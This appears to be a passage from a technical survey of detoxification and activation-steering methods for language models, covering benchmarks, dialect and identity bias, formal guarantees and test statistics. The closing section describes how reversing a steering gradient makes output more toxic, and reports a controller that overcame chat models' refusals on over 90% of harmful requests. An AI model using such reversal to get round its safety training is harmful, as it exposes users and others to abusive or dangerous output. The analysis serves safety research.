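PPLM's 43% drop on non-toxic prompts falls between the two earlier benchmark results, about two thirds in 2020 and almost nothing in 2021. It is easier to interpret than the 2020 result because the steered and unsteered versions used the same model and the same 90% sampling rule. Poor settings are less likely than in the 2021 test because the first author of the PPLM paper was on the team.

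The table also offers a rough version of the most important comparison for judging PPLM, between following a classifier's gradient and using a classifier to choose among drafts. Choosing among at most four drafts (output filtering) worked far better and took much less computation. The comparison is inexact because output filtering used a fine-tuned BERT model, a much stronger classifier than PPLM's single layer. Adding PPLM to output filtering still helped a little, but with both filters in place it no longer changed toxicity probability.

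### What raters found in the texts that still scored high

Welbl and colleagues then prepared 300 texts for each method, each up to 100 tokens long and cut at the end of a sentence. They deliberately included many texts with high Perspective scores, then weighted the ratings to correct for this. At least three people from a pool of 49 judged each text. The raters also saw the prompt, which the standard benchmark leaves out of its scoring, and decided whether the continuation added to the prompt's toxicity.

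Agreement among the raters was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48. They found the instructions unclear on several kinds of text, including sarcasm, neutral reports of war or crime, and quotations of abuse. About 62% of them said at some point that the work affected their wellbeing more than similar tasks without toxic text.

The ratings confirmed that the interventions reduced toxicity, and methods with lower Perspective scores generally had lower human ratings too. But among texts that Perspective scored above 0.75, people judged a far smaller share to be toxic after detoxification than before. After strong interventions, most of the texts that Perspective still flagged were false alarms, including a description of a Belgian-style beer (0.90) and an advertisement for double bass lessons (0.95).

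This happens partly because detoxification makes toxic texts rarer. Even if a scorer's error rates stay the same, a smaller share of the texts it flags will then be toxic. Suppose it flags 80% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 500 of 10,000 texts are toxic, it flags 400 toxic texts and 95 harmless ones, so 81% of the texts it flags are toxic. If detoxification leaves only 25 toxic texts, it flags 20 of those and about 100 harmless ones, so only 17% are toxic.

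False alarms were more common for some subjects than others. Without any intervention, the word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the model's texts and in 4.1% of those scoring above 0.5. With the strictest training-data filter, the share among texts scoring above 0.5 rose to 30.2%. For "muslim", that share rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One of the researchers read 50 randomly chosen continuations to estimate the false-alarm rate, and judged 32% harmless, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. A developer who kept lowering the scores would increasingly remove mentions of gay and Muslim people instead of abuse.

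The evidence that human ratings and Perspective scores increasingly disagree is weaker for PPLM alone. Their rank correlation was 0.49 without intervention and 0.59 with PPLM, but 0.30 with the strictest training-data filter and 0.17 with both kinds of filtering. One likely reason is that PPLM left more toxic text for Perspective to detect.

Raters saw little difference in text quality. They judged 98% of the texts grammatical both with PPLM and without any intervention, and found PPLM's slightly more consistent with the prompt (96% against 92%). However, the researchers had discarded PPLM's most repetitive texts before the rating. Volunteers in the original PPLM test rated texts without this filter, so the two results don't conflict.

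### Text about women and ethnic minorities

To measure what a detoxified model had lost, Welbl and colleagues tested how well it predicted existing text about different groups. They tested the models trained on filtered data, not PPLM. They used loss, the average of −log p over tokens, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual token. Perplexity is exp(loss), so lower is better for both.

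On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the original model predicted text about women and men almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering the training data increased both losses, but more for women. It also increased the loss more for sentences about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans than for those about European Americans. The increase was largest for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best, with a loss of 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans.

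Only about 0.07% of C4's documents contain African American English, and the original model predicted tweets in this dialect less well than tweets in White-aligned English, the researchers' term for English more typical of white users. Its losses were 5.53 and 4.77, which correspond to perplexities of about 252 and 118, and filtering widened the gap.

Welbl and colleagues also used the tweets as prompts. According to Perspective, the unfiltered model's toxicity probability was 0.72 after African American English and 0.59 after White-aligned English. Strict filtering reduced these to 0.22 and 0.14. Human raters found little difference between the two groups, with average toxicity ratings of 0.11 and 0.10 for the unfiltered model and 0.02 and 0.04 for the filtered one. With only 100 texts per group, differences this small could be chance. The gap in Perspective's scores may come largely from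 Perspective itself, which scored 27.9% of the African American English tweets themselves above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the others.

A small increase in loss does not prove that a method treats groups equally. Welbl and colleagues demonstrate this for a filter that generates drafts until it accepts one, and accepts even the worst draft with some minimum probability ε. For a document of n tokens, such a filter can increase the loss per token by at most

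−ln(ε) / n

If the filter rejected all but one in 100 million drafts about female actors (ε = 10⁻⁸), the loss per token on a 100-token document would rise by no more than 0.18. The model would almost never write about an actress, yet a test based on loss would show it as only slightly worse, so such tests can reveal bias but can't rule it out.

### Four methods tested on paired tweets

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods on the medium-sized GPT-2, namely PPLM, GeDi, further training on non-toxic text, and a filter that generates ten drafts and keeps the one that PPLM's classifier rates least toxic. All four used public comments released by Jigsaw as training data. The researchers left out the comments that annotators disagreed on most, those that 10% to 50% had labelled toxic.

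They tested the models on three sets of tweets that Perspective classified as non-toxic. Two sets contained the same messages, once in White-aligned English and once in African American English. The third contained 1,000 tweets, each with at least one of 26 words for minority groups, such as "lesbian", "latino" or "muslim".

PPLM multiplied GPT-2's perplexity by 2.1 on White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets that mention minorities. Liu and colleagues measured a much smaller increase, but in the perplexity of PPLM's own output. A steered model can generate fluent sentences and still predict people's writing poorly, for example because steering has made certain words less probable.

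Xu and colleagues varied GeDi's steering strength to see how the bias grows. Unsteered GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. As they increased the strength, the ratio rose to almost 400. This overstates the difference a reader would notice, because a few words to which the model assigns almost no probability can raise perplexity enormously. At GeDi's default strength the perplexities were nearly infinite, although people can still read its output. Even so, the bias clearly grew with steering strength, and the researchers found the same pattern with the other methods that affect perplexity.

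They then asked crowdworkers to compare text from the detoxified models with text from ordinary GPT-2. The prompts were the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect, and the models added 30 tokens to each. Three people compared the two continuations in each pair for toxicity, fluency, style and relevance to the prompt.

All four methods produced less toxic text than GPT-2. The filter reduced toxicity least, because GPT-2 rarely wrote a harmless continuation of a toxic prompt, so ten drafts often contained nothing acceptable. Raters judged the text from every method except further training less fluent than GPT-2's. After prompts in African American English, the detoxified texts scored worse on all three measures of quality, especially relevance. Raters preferred GeDi's continuations for relevance only half as often as after White-aligned prompts.

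In one pair of prompts, the writer describes confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman. PPLM continued the White-aligned version with the writer wanting the man to leave, but the African American English version with a remark about heaven and Michigan. This is a single example, but it fits the raters' finding that detoxified models tended to change the subject.

The human test was small, with 50 prompts per dialect shared among four methods, so it can't reliably rank the methods. Some of the damage comes from training on comments and testing on tweets. That mismatch affects both dialects, though it may be worse for African American English if the comments contain less of it. But the perplexity results agree with the ratings, and Welbl and colleagues found a similar gap with a different model and method. Together, these findings are strong evidence that detoxification harms language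 by and about minorities more than other language.

### How biased labels produce a biased gradient

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments. Abusive writers target minority groups, so words for those groups appear often in toxic comments. A classifier trained on such data can treat the words themselves as signs of abuse. Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw documented this in 2018 in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. Hartmann and colleagues recount that harmless sentences in that study, such as "I am a gay man", scored as toxic merely because they named an identity.

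Toxicity labels are often wrong for text written in dialect. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues found that annotators who don't know African American English tend to misjudge it as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels learns to make the same mistake.

Steering turns either kind of bias into a change in the text. Suppose a classifier adds sᵢ to its toxicity output if the next word is word i. Averaged over the language model's next-word probabilities p, the expected addition is s̄ = Σ pᵢsᵢ. Its gradient with respect to the logit of word i is

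∂s̄/∂uᵢ = pᵢ · (sᵢ − s̄)

A step against this gradient makes a word less likely if its score is above the average, and more likely if its score is below it. Take the prompt "My brother is" and a biased classifier that gives "gay" a score of 2 and the other two candidates a score of 0. To keep the example simple, the step changes the logits directly and has a length of 1:

| Next word | Classifier's score | Before the step | After the step |
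|---|---|---|---|
| "gay" | 2 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| "tall" | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| "kind" | 0 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

None of the three sentences is abusive, but one step has removed two thirds of the probability of "gay". The formula also implies that the bias does most harm in friendly text. When every other candidate is harmless, "gay" has the highest score, so the step makes it less likely. PPLM makes this worse because it takes a full step even when the gradient is tiny. If several insults with a score of 4 were likely candidates, the average could rise above 2, and the step would make "gay" more likely.

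Dialect affects the toxicity score through many words at once. PPLM can't change the words of a prompt in African American English, but it can lower the average score by continuing in a different style or on a different subject. This may be why raters found the continuations less relevant.

Hartmann and colleagues report that the Perspective classifier flags too much African American English and LGBTQ content and too little hate against marginalised groups. Steering with a similar classifier could therefore suppress ordinary conversation about a group while leaving some of the hostility in place. Xu and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam, as an example of uneven avoidance.

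### Possible remedies

Developers can balance the training data so that a word for a minority group is no more common in toxic comments than in harmless ones. If 40 of 100 comments containing "gay" are toxic, but only 10% of all comments are, a developer could add 300 harmless comments with the word. Then 40 of 400, or 10%, would be toxic, and the word alone would no longer predict the label. For dialect, adding examples would help only if the new labels were correct. Sap and colleagues propose reminding annotators of a writer's likely race or dialect, and Xu and colleagues suggest better annotation and labelling schemes, though these can cost more.

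Data alone may not be enough to remove the bias. Xu and colleagues took the comments for their experiment from a Jigsaw competition meant to reduce unintended bias, yet the bias remained. They also note that even the best methods for training accurate models on biased data are far from perfect.

A classifier could instead consider context, such as who is speaking, whom the text is about and what came before. Hartmann and colleagues recommend this for any successor to Perspective, because it would help distinguish an attack from a reply to one, or a slur from the same word used within the group it describes. It would also require more personal data about writers and their targets.

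Context is harder to define when the writer is a language model. Welbl and colleagues argue that generated text should not normally include reclaimed slurs, even those that members of a group can safely use, because a language model has no identity. They accept that some applications will need an exception. Their argument applies only to slurs, not to neutral words for a group or the grammar of a dialect. A context-aware classifier would probably also be larger than PPLM's single layer, so each gradient step would take more computation.

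Another option is to steer only when the toxicity score exceeds a limit, as Kumar and colleagues do in MuCoLa. Most harmless text would then avoid the unnecessary edits that PPLM makes. But the limit relies on the same biased score. If steering began at a Perspective score of 0.5, it would affect 27.9% of the African American English tweets in Welbl and colleagues' data but only 15.4% of the White-aligned ones. MuCoLa's benchmark limit was much stricter, at 0.01. With a classifier that treats mentioning a minority as a sign of toxicity, few sentences that do so would probably score below that limit.

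Intervening selectively therefore reduces the total number of harmful edits, but a larger share of those that remain can affect minority language. Combining selective intervention with a less biased classifier should work better than either change alone. Running MuCoLa on Xu and colleagues' paired tweets would show how much MuCoLa's limit helps.

### Evidence from newer models

Most of the direct evidence on how detoxification affects language by and about minorities comes from models that date from 2021 or earlier. Research from 2025 and 2026 shows that the conditions that led to the problem still exist.

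*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a toxicity classifier with public weights that developers could use for steering. On average, it scored text in African American English 1.8 times as high for toxicity as text in Standard American English, and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". Its gradient is therefore likely to push a language model away from African American English. These ratios don't show how many harmless sentences would cross a given threshold, because a ratio can be large even when both scores are low.

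Reward models, which guide both preference training and newer steering methods such as RE-Control, have a similar problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites work by Mire and colleagues, who found that reward models were 4% less accurate on average with African American text and often preferred White Mainstream English. A developer who replaces a toxicity classifier with a general reward model may therefore reintroduce the same bias.

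Safety training has not removed dialect bias from language models themselves. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and C., 2026) gave models tweets with the same intended meaning in both dialects and measured which stereotypes the models associated with the writers. The bias grew when the prompt named the dialect, and it remained pronounced after safety training.

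Models also still tend to favour Standard American English when they continue a text written in African American English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found this systematic preference in six instruction-tuned models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Grammatical features triggered it more strongly than other features, especially double negatives such as "ain't nobody".

In the same study, the researchers used steering to reduce the bias. They found the layers most responsible for it and shifted the hidden states there along a direction associated with the dialect. The improvement was about twice that of the best alternative among prompting, other decoding methods and further training, and the models largely kept their fluency in Standard American English. Editing hidden states can therefore make a model better or worse at continuing a dialect, depending on the direction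 of the edit.

These newer studies did not measure how much detoxification adds to the bias. A current model may do better than GPT-2 because it has learned from more text in African American English, or its safety training may have already given it a stronger preference for standard English. Repeating Xu and colleagues' test on such a model, with and without steering, would show which is closer to the truth.

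## What can be guaranteed, and under what conditions

Benchmarks and human ratings measure how steering performed on particular prompts. A mathematical guarantee holds for every input that meets its assumptions, but its value depends on what it covers. A developer who wants less toxic text could ask for any of four promises. Each needs the assumptions in the rows above it as well as its own:

| Promise | Extra assumption |
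|---|---|
| The classifier's score falls at this hidden state | The score varies smoothly and the step is small enough |
| The score of the finished text falls | The edit changes the words the model goes on to write, and later words don't undo the gain |
| People find less of the text toxic | Texts that lose their high scores also lose their harm |
| People find none of the text toxic | The classifier misses nothing and checks every text |

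Researchers' theorems for these methods mostly concern hidden states, and none of them covers people's judgement.

### When a gradient step must lower the score

Let f(h) be the toxicity score at a hidden state h, and let g be its gradient there. The score is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. For any edit d, this limits how far the score can bend away from a straight line:

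f(h + d) ≤ f(h) + g · d + (L/2)‖d‖²

A plain gradient step uses d = −αg. Substituting it gives the descent inequality:

f(h − αg) ≤ f(h) − α(1 − Lα/2)‖g‖²

The score therefore falls whenever the gradient isn't zero and α is below 2/L. Setting α to 1/L gives the largest guaranteed fall, ‖g‖²/(2L).

For the made-up classifier that computes 2a − b, L is 0.48. At the hidden state (1, 0.5), the score is 0.82 and ‖g‖² is 0.11, so a step with α = 1/L must lower the score to 0.70 or less. The score falls further, to 0.49, than the inequality guarantees, because the inequality is based on the worst curvature anywhere. For a score that depends on a whole transformer, nobody knows L, so a developer can't tell whether a given step size is small enough.

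PPLM divides the gradient by its length, so d = −αg/‖g‖ and the bound becomes f(h) − α‖g‖ + Lα²/2. This guarantees that the score falls only if ‖g‖ > Lα/2. With a step of 0.5, the guarantee for the toy classifier requires a gradient longer than 0.12, but at a score of 0.02 the gradient is only 0.04 long. The toy score would still fall because this classifier has no minimum to overshoot, though a score that passes through many layers may well have one. PPLM also adds a KL penalty before it computes the gradient, so a step that lowers the total can still raise the classifier's term.

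A guaranteed fall in the classifier's score would also apply only to the blend of next tokens, not to a real word. In the earlier example, the toy classifier reads embeddings and scores "idiot" 0.98, "friend" 0.12 and "man" 0.73. If the model is 52% likely to write "idiot" and 48% likely to write "friend", the blend scores 0.75, while the words' average score, weighted by probability, is 0.57. If steering makes "man" certain, the blend's score falls to 0.73, but the average rises to 0.73.

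Fusion then mixes the steered probabilities with the original ones, which can restore some of the probability that an insult had lost. The software then samples one token, which may still be the insult. Each new token changes the text and therefore f, so a decrease in the score at each token doesn't guarantee a lower score for the whole text.

### TIDE's claim to be near-optimal

TIDE estimates the gradient of the finished continuation's score, so a guarantee for it would apply to the text rather than to hidden states. Saglam and Kalogerias describe TIDE as a near-optimal way to steer a model by changing the prompt's embeddings, under standard regularity assumptions. In a comparison of 14 detoxification methods, they list only TIDE, SASA and one other as having an optimality guarantee.

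The mathematics concerns the difference between two gradients. One belongs to the score Φ, and the other to Φ_μ, the average score under random changes of size μ. If Φ is L-smooth, the difference is at most

C · μ · L · (Td)^(3/2)

where C is a constant, T is the number of tokens in the prompt and d is the number of values in each embedding. For a ten-token prompt to Llama 3.1-8B, the last factor is about 8.3 million, so the bound is useful only if μL is tiny. Saglam and Kalogerias write that the smoothness conditions are "not directly verifiable" when one can only query the scorer.

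They may not hold. At a temperature of zero, a model always writes the same text for a given input. A tiny change to the embeddings either leaves that text unchanged or switches it to a different one with a different score, and because the score can jump this way, no finite L exists. At TIDE's usual temperature of 0.1, the average score over many draws varies smoothly, but it can change almost as abruptly, which would make L very large.

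Even an exact gradient gives the best direction only for a small step. In their sensitivity tests, Saglam and Kalogerias found that more perturbations per step did not always lower toxicity because, they explain, the search can end in different local minima. Their view that detoxification within this kind of steering "appears largely resolved by TIDE" therefore goes well beyond what the theory supports.

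TIDE's stopping rule gives a simpler guarantee that doesn't require Φ to be smooth. Any continuation shown to the user has scored below 0.5, provided the software shows the same text it scored. Best-of-n selection gives the same guarantee if it never returns a text that fails this test. Neither method is guaranteed to find a passing text within a fixed number of attempts.

### Keeping hidden states within a limit

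Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, distinguish steering, which pushes hidden states in a helpful direction, from control, which keeps them within specified limits. They train a linear probe at each layer to predict a text's toxicity score from its hidden state x. The prediction is σ(w · x), where w holds the probe's weights. During generation, whenever the prediction exceeds a limit p, the software adds the shortest vector that brings it back to p:

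θ = [ln(p/(1 − p)) − w · x] / ‖w‖² · w

If the prediction is already within the limit, the software adds nothing. The formula involves no backward pass, so it takes very little time.

With the toy classifier as the probe and a limit of 0.1, the hidden state moves from (1, 0.5) to about (−0.48, 1.24), and the probe's score falls from 0.82 to exactly 0.1. In the three-word vocabulary, the probability of "idiot" falls from 0.51 to 0.03. The theorem doesn't guarantee this second drop, which depends on the probe's direction also affecting the choice of words.

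LiSeCo gives a stronger guarantee for the probe's score than the descent inequality does, because it needs no estimate of L and brings the score to the limit in one step. Cheng and Amo Alonso first tried to find the smallest combination of edits across all layers, but that problem has no closed-form solution, so they solve it one layer at a time. The total edit may be larger than necessary, but the limit still holds at every layer they control.

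The LiSeCo paper acknowledges that a guarantee about the text itself would need "rigid assumptions", and it treats the effect on the output as a hypothesis to test. The probes predicted a RoBERTa classifier's toxicity score, not people's judgement, with about 90% accuracy. They also learned from the last hidden state of complete comments, whereas LiSeCo applies them to unfinished sentences.

Cheng and Amo Alonso tested three models on between 160 and 186 prompts each, half of which had led the unsteered model to write something toxic. The probes' scores stayed within the chosen range, and the reduction in toxicity was competitive with other methods. The same RoBERTa classifier labelled the probes' training data and evaluated the results, so any abuse it fails to detect would be missing from both the training labels and the evaluation.

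### The error that proportional steering leaves

A theorem can also establish what a method fails to do. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, analyse steering methods that add a multiple of the difference between two average hidden states, one for desirable texts and one for undesirable texts. They treat this difference as an error e that steering should reduce to zero. From one layer to the next, it follows

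e(k + 1) = A · (e(k) − u(k)) + w(k)

Here u(k) is the edit at layer k, A describes how the layer passes differences on, and w(k) is a disturbance that arises because individual texts differ from the average.

In proportional steering, the edit is a fixed multiple of the current error, so it weakens as the error shrinks. Suppose the error e is a single number, A is 0.9, the disturbance w is 0.1, and the edit is half the error. The error then settles where e = 0.9(e − 0.5e) + 0.1, which is about 0.18. Even an edit equal to the whole error would leave an error of 0.1. Nguyen and colleagues prove that proportional steering always leaves some error when the disturbance settles at a nonzero value.

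The edit can also include an integral term, which grows with the sum of past errors, and a derivative term, which damps the overshoot that the integral term can cause. In the one-number example, a suitable integral term would reduce the error to zero. In a real model, the integral term provably cancels only the part of the disturbance that edits can counteract through A. The proof also requires that the layers don't amplify the error too much and that the integral term isn't too strong.

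This residual error is a difference between average hidden states, not a rate of toxic text. The result covers methods such as ActAdd and Mean-AcT, but not PPLM, which computes new gradients at every token.

Nguyen and colleagues added the new terms to Mean-AcT and tested the result on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives the share of texts that each scorer labelled toxic, averaged over ten runs:

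| Model | Scorer | Unsteered | Mean-AcT | With the new terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | RoBERTa classifier | 4.17% | 0.68% | 0.51% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Language-model judge | 13.42% | 3.23% | 2.90% |
| Llama-3-8B | RoBERTa classifier | 5.80% | 1.21% | 0.72% |
| Llama-3-8B | Language-model judge | 15.00% | 5.09% | 4.36% |

On Gemma, the improvement over Mean-AcT is no larger than the variation between runs, and on Llama it is only slightly clearer. The difference between the two scorers' results is much larger. The full method reduced toxic texts about eightfold by the classifier's count and three- to fivefold by the judge's, and the judge's count of the toxic texts that remained was about six times the classifier's.

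Skifstad and colleagues prove a related bound for A-LQR on how far the hidden states can stray from a planned path, given their starting deviation and the errors that accumulate from treating each layer as linear. The bound depends on how strongly each layer curves, which they estimated from the largest values in a sample of runs. Ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B stayed within the bound, but another text could produce more curvature than any in the sample.

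Entesari and colleagues instead bound how much steering changes the model's predictions. For an edit u to the last hidden state, the KL divergence between the steered and original next-token distributions is at most ½s²‖u‖², where s is the largest factor by which the output matrix W can stretch a vector. Adding these bounds over all tokens gives a bound for the whole text.

A small KL divergence limits the benefits of steering as well as the damage. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any kind of text can change by at most √(KL/2). If the divergence for whole texts is 0.02, steering can't change the share of toxic texts by more than 10 percentage points.

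### No violations in 1,000 texts

Cardei, Christopher and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Discrete Diffusion*, place a limit on the finished text's score. They use a diffusion language model that holds a probability distribution over words for every position. After each refinement, their software looks for the closest set of distributions whose most likely words form a text with a toxicity score no higher than a threshold τ. It minimises

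KL(x′ ‖ y) + λΔ + (μ/2)Δ², where Δ = max(0, score − τ)

Here x′ holds the model's distributions and y holds the adjusted ones. While the text's toxicity score is over the threshold, the software increases the weights λ and μ, so passing the classifier gradually becomes more important than staying close to the original. The gradient comes from a Gumbel-softmax approximation.

Their theorem bounds the distance D from the current distributions to the allowed set. With a constant α, which is proportional to the step size, each refinement gives

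D(next) ≤ (1 − α) · D(current) + α²G²

where G limits the size of the model's own gradient. If D starts at 1, α is 0.1 and G is 1, the bound falls to 0.41 after ten refinements and approaches 0.1, but never goes lower. The theorem therefore promises distributions near the allowed set, not inside it.

It also assumes that the set is prox-regular, which roughly means that any point close to the set has a single nearest point in it. The set of texts that a neural classifier scores below a threshold may not have this property. For constraints as irregular as toxicity, Cardei and colleagues rely on experiments.

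They generated 1,000 texts from prompts with toxicity scores above 0.5. The table gives the percentage of texts over each threshold:

| Method | Over 0.25 | Over 0.50 | Over 0.75 | Mean perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 33.2% | 21.6% | 13.1% | 18.8 |
| GPT-2 with PPLM | 16.1% | 8.4% | 4.0% | 46.4 |
| GPT-2 with FUDGE, stronger setting | 30.6% | 19.6% | 11.7% | 81.8 |
| Diffusion model, unsteered | 32.1% | 23.2% | 17.2% | 46.7 |
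| Diffusion model, limit of 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 61.6 |

The absence of violations probably comes from the search, which keeps strengthening the steering until the text passes, rather than from the theorem. Cardei and colleagues report that the search found a passing text in every test case. Average perplexity rose by about a third, but a language-model judge rated the text as coherent as before. PPLM reduced violations at the 0.50 threshold by 61%, but its coherence rating fell from 42.7 to 18.9.

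The classifier used for the limit was a GPT-Neo model fine-tuned on Jigsaw's comments, and it was apparently also used to count violations. If so, the result shows that the search works, but not that people would find the texts harmless. Toxicity can't be checked exactly, unlike another task in the same study, in which the model had to write a sentence with a given word in third-to-last place. A program could verify the word's position, so passing the check meant achieving the goal.

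### How much harm a classifier lets through

Suppose 5% of a model's texts are harmful. A classifier catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 texts:

- 50 are harmful, of which the classifier flags 40 and misses 10.
- 950 are harmless, of which it flags about 47 and passes about 903.

If the developer discards every flagged text, about 913 remain. All of them are within the classifier's limit, but 10 (1.1%) are harmful. More than half of the discarded texts were harmless.

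Generating more drafts doesn't help, because every text that passes has the same 1.1% chance of being harmful. Reducing that chance to 0.1% would require a classifier that catches about 98% of harmful texts with the same rate of false alarms. The chance also depends on the prompts. If half of the texts were harmful before filtering, 17% of those that passed would be harmful.

### Why optimising can do worse than discarding

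Discarding flagged texts can't create new harmful ones. It makes every text that passes more likely by the same factor (1.1 in this example), whether or not the text is harmful.

Steering changes what the model writes. Suppose it rewrites the 40 harmful texts that the classifier caught until they all pass, but 10 of the new versions are still harmful. With the 10 that the classifier missed, 20 of the 1,000 texts are harmful, or 2%, although all 1,000 pass the classifier. In this example, steering would leave a smaller share of harmful texts than discarding only if fewer than about 1 in 40 of the rewritten texts remained harmful.

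A gradient search is more likely than random drafting to find the classifier's mistakes, because it follows any change that lowers the toxicity score, whether or not the text becomes less toxic. Entesari and colleagues note that optimising an imperfect reward can favour outputs that exploit its flaws.

Staying close to the original model helps keep the text fluent, but it doesn't stop toxic text from getting past the classifier. The nearest text that passes may be the same insult, reworded so that neither the steering classifier nor a similar classifier used for scoring recognises it.

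Steering does not necessarily do worse than discarding toxic texts. If nearly all the rewritten texts are harmless, steering removes the harm without discarding anything. To find out, researchers would need to run both approaches with the same classifier and prompts, and have people rate the resulting texts.

### What zero failures can prove

If a fraction p of a system's texts fail, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after n trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

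If none of 1,000 texts fails, the limit is 0.3%. A service with that failure rate would produce 3,000 failures per million texts. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take 3 million texts without a failure.

In the TIDE test at a temperature of 1.0, none of the roughly 30,000 final texts scored 0.5 or higher. If the texts were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.01%. But they came from 1,199 prompts, and repeated samples from the same prompt aren't fully independent, so any failures might all come from a few unusual prompts. The upper limit on the share of prompts that lead to failures is 0.25%.

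The result also covers only the kind of failure that the test can detect. If an independent classifier catches 80% of harmful texts and flags none out of 1,000, the rate of harm is at most about 0.4%, provided that the classifier catches the same share of harm in steered text. This assumption fails if the steering continues until the same classifier accepts the text. The classifier then can't flag any of the output, harmful or not, so a count of zero sets no limit on harm. Human ratings avoid this problem but cover fewer texts. Welbl and colleagues collected ratings for 300 texts per method, and even if raters had found none of them harmful, the limit would be 1%.

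No number of trials can prove that a steered model never produces toxic text. Steering can't guarantee this either, because softmax gives every word a probability above zero. Blocking a list of words wouldn't guarantee it, because text can be abusive without them.

### Prompts and users that adapt

The 3/n limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as those in the test. Attackers look for unusual prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 defeats the steering. A random test of 1,000 prompts would miss every such prompt 99% of the time, but an attacker who learns from the model's responses needs to find only one. PPLM's success against adversarial prefixes doesn't show whether it would withstand such an attacker, because the search program had tuned the prefixes to the unsteered model.

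LiSeCo's guarantee holds for every prompt because it corrects any hidden state whose probe score exceeds its limit. A prompt could still lead to abusive text while the probe's score stays low. A realistic test would therefore let attackers adapt to the complete system, including the steering and any filters, and have people judge the output.

The mathematics also works in reverse. If f is L-smooth, a step along the gradient instead of against it gives

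f(h + αg) ≥ f(h) + α(1 − Lα/2)‖g‖²

so the conditions that guarantee a fall in toxicity also guarantee a rise when someone reverses the sign. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that "nearly the same mechanism" could produce more toxic language, but judge that their work does more good than harm. Saglam and Kalogerias make the same point about TIDE. They doubt that the reversed version would be of much use to an attacker, since they designed TIDE for pretrained models that simply continue a text.

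That reassurance is weaker for chatbots, because an attacker may want to undo their safety training. Nguyen and colleagues also tested their controller for this purpose, and it overcame the refusals of two chat models on more than 90% of harmful requests.

People who use a model through an ordinary text interface can't reverse the steering, because the provider controls the hidden states. Anyone who runs the model from its published weights can reverse it or switch it off. A guarantee for a steered model therefore protects other people only if whoever runs the model leaves the steering in place.
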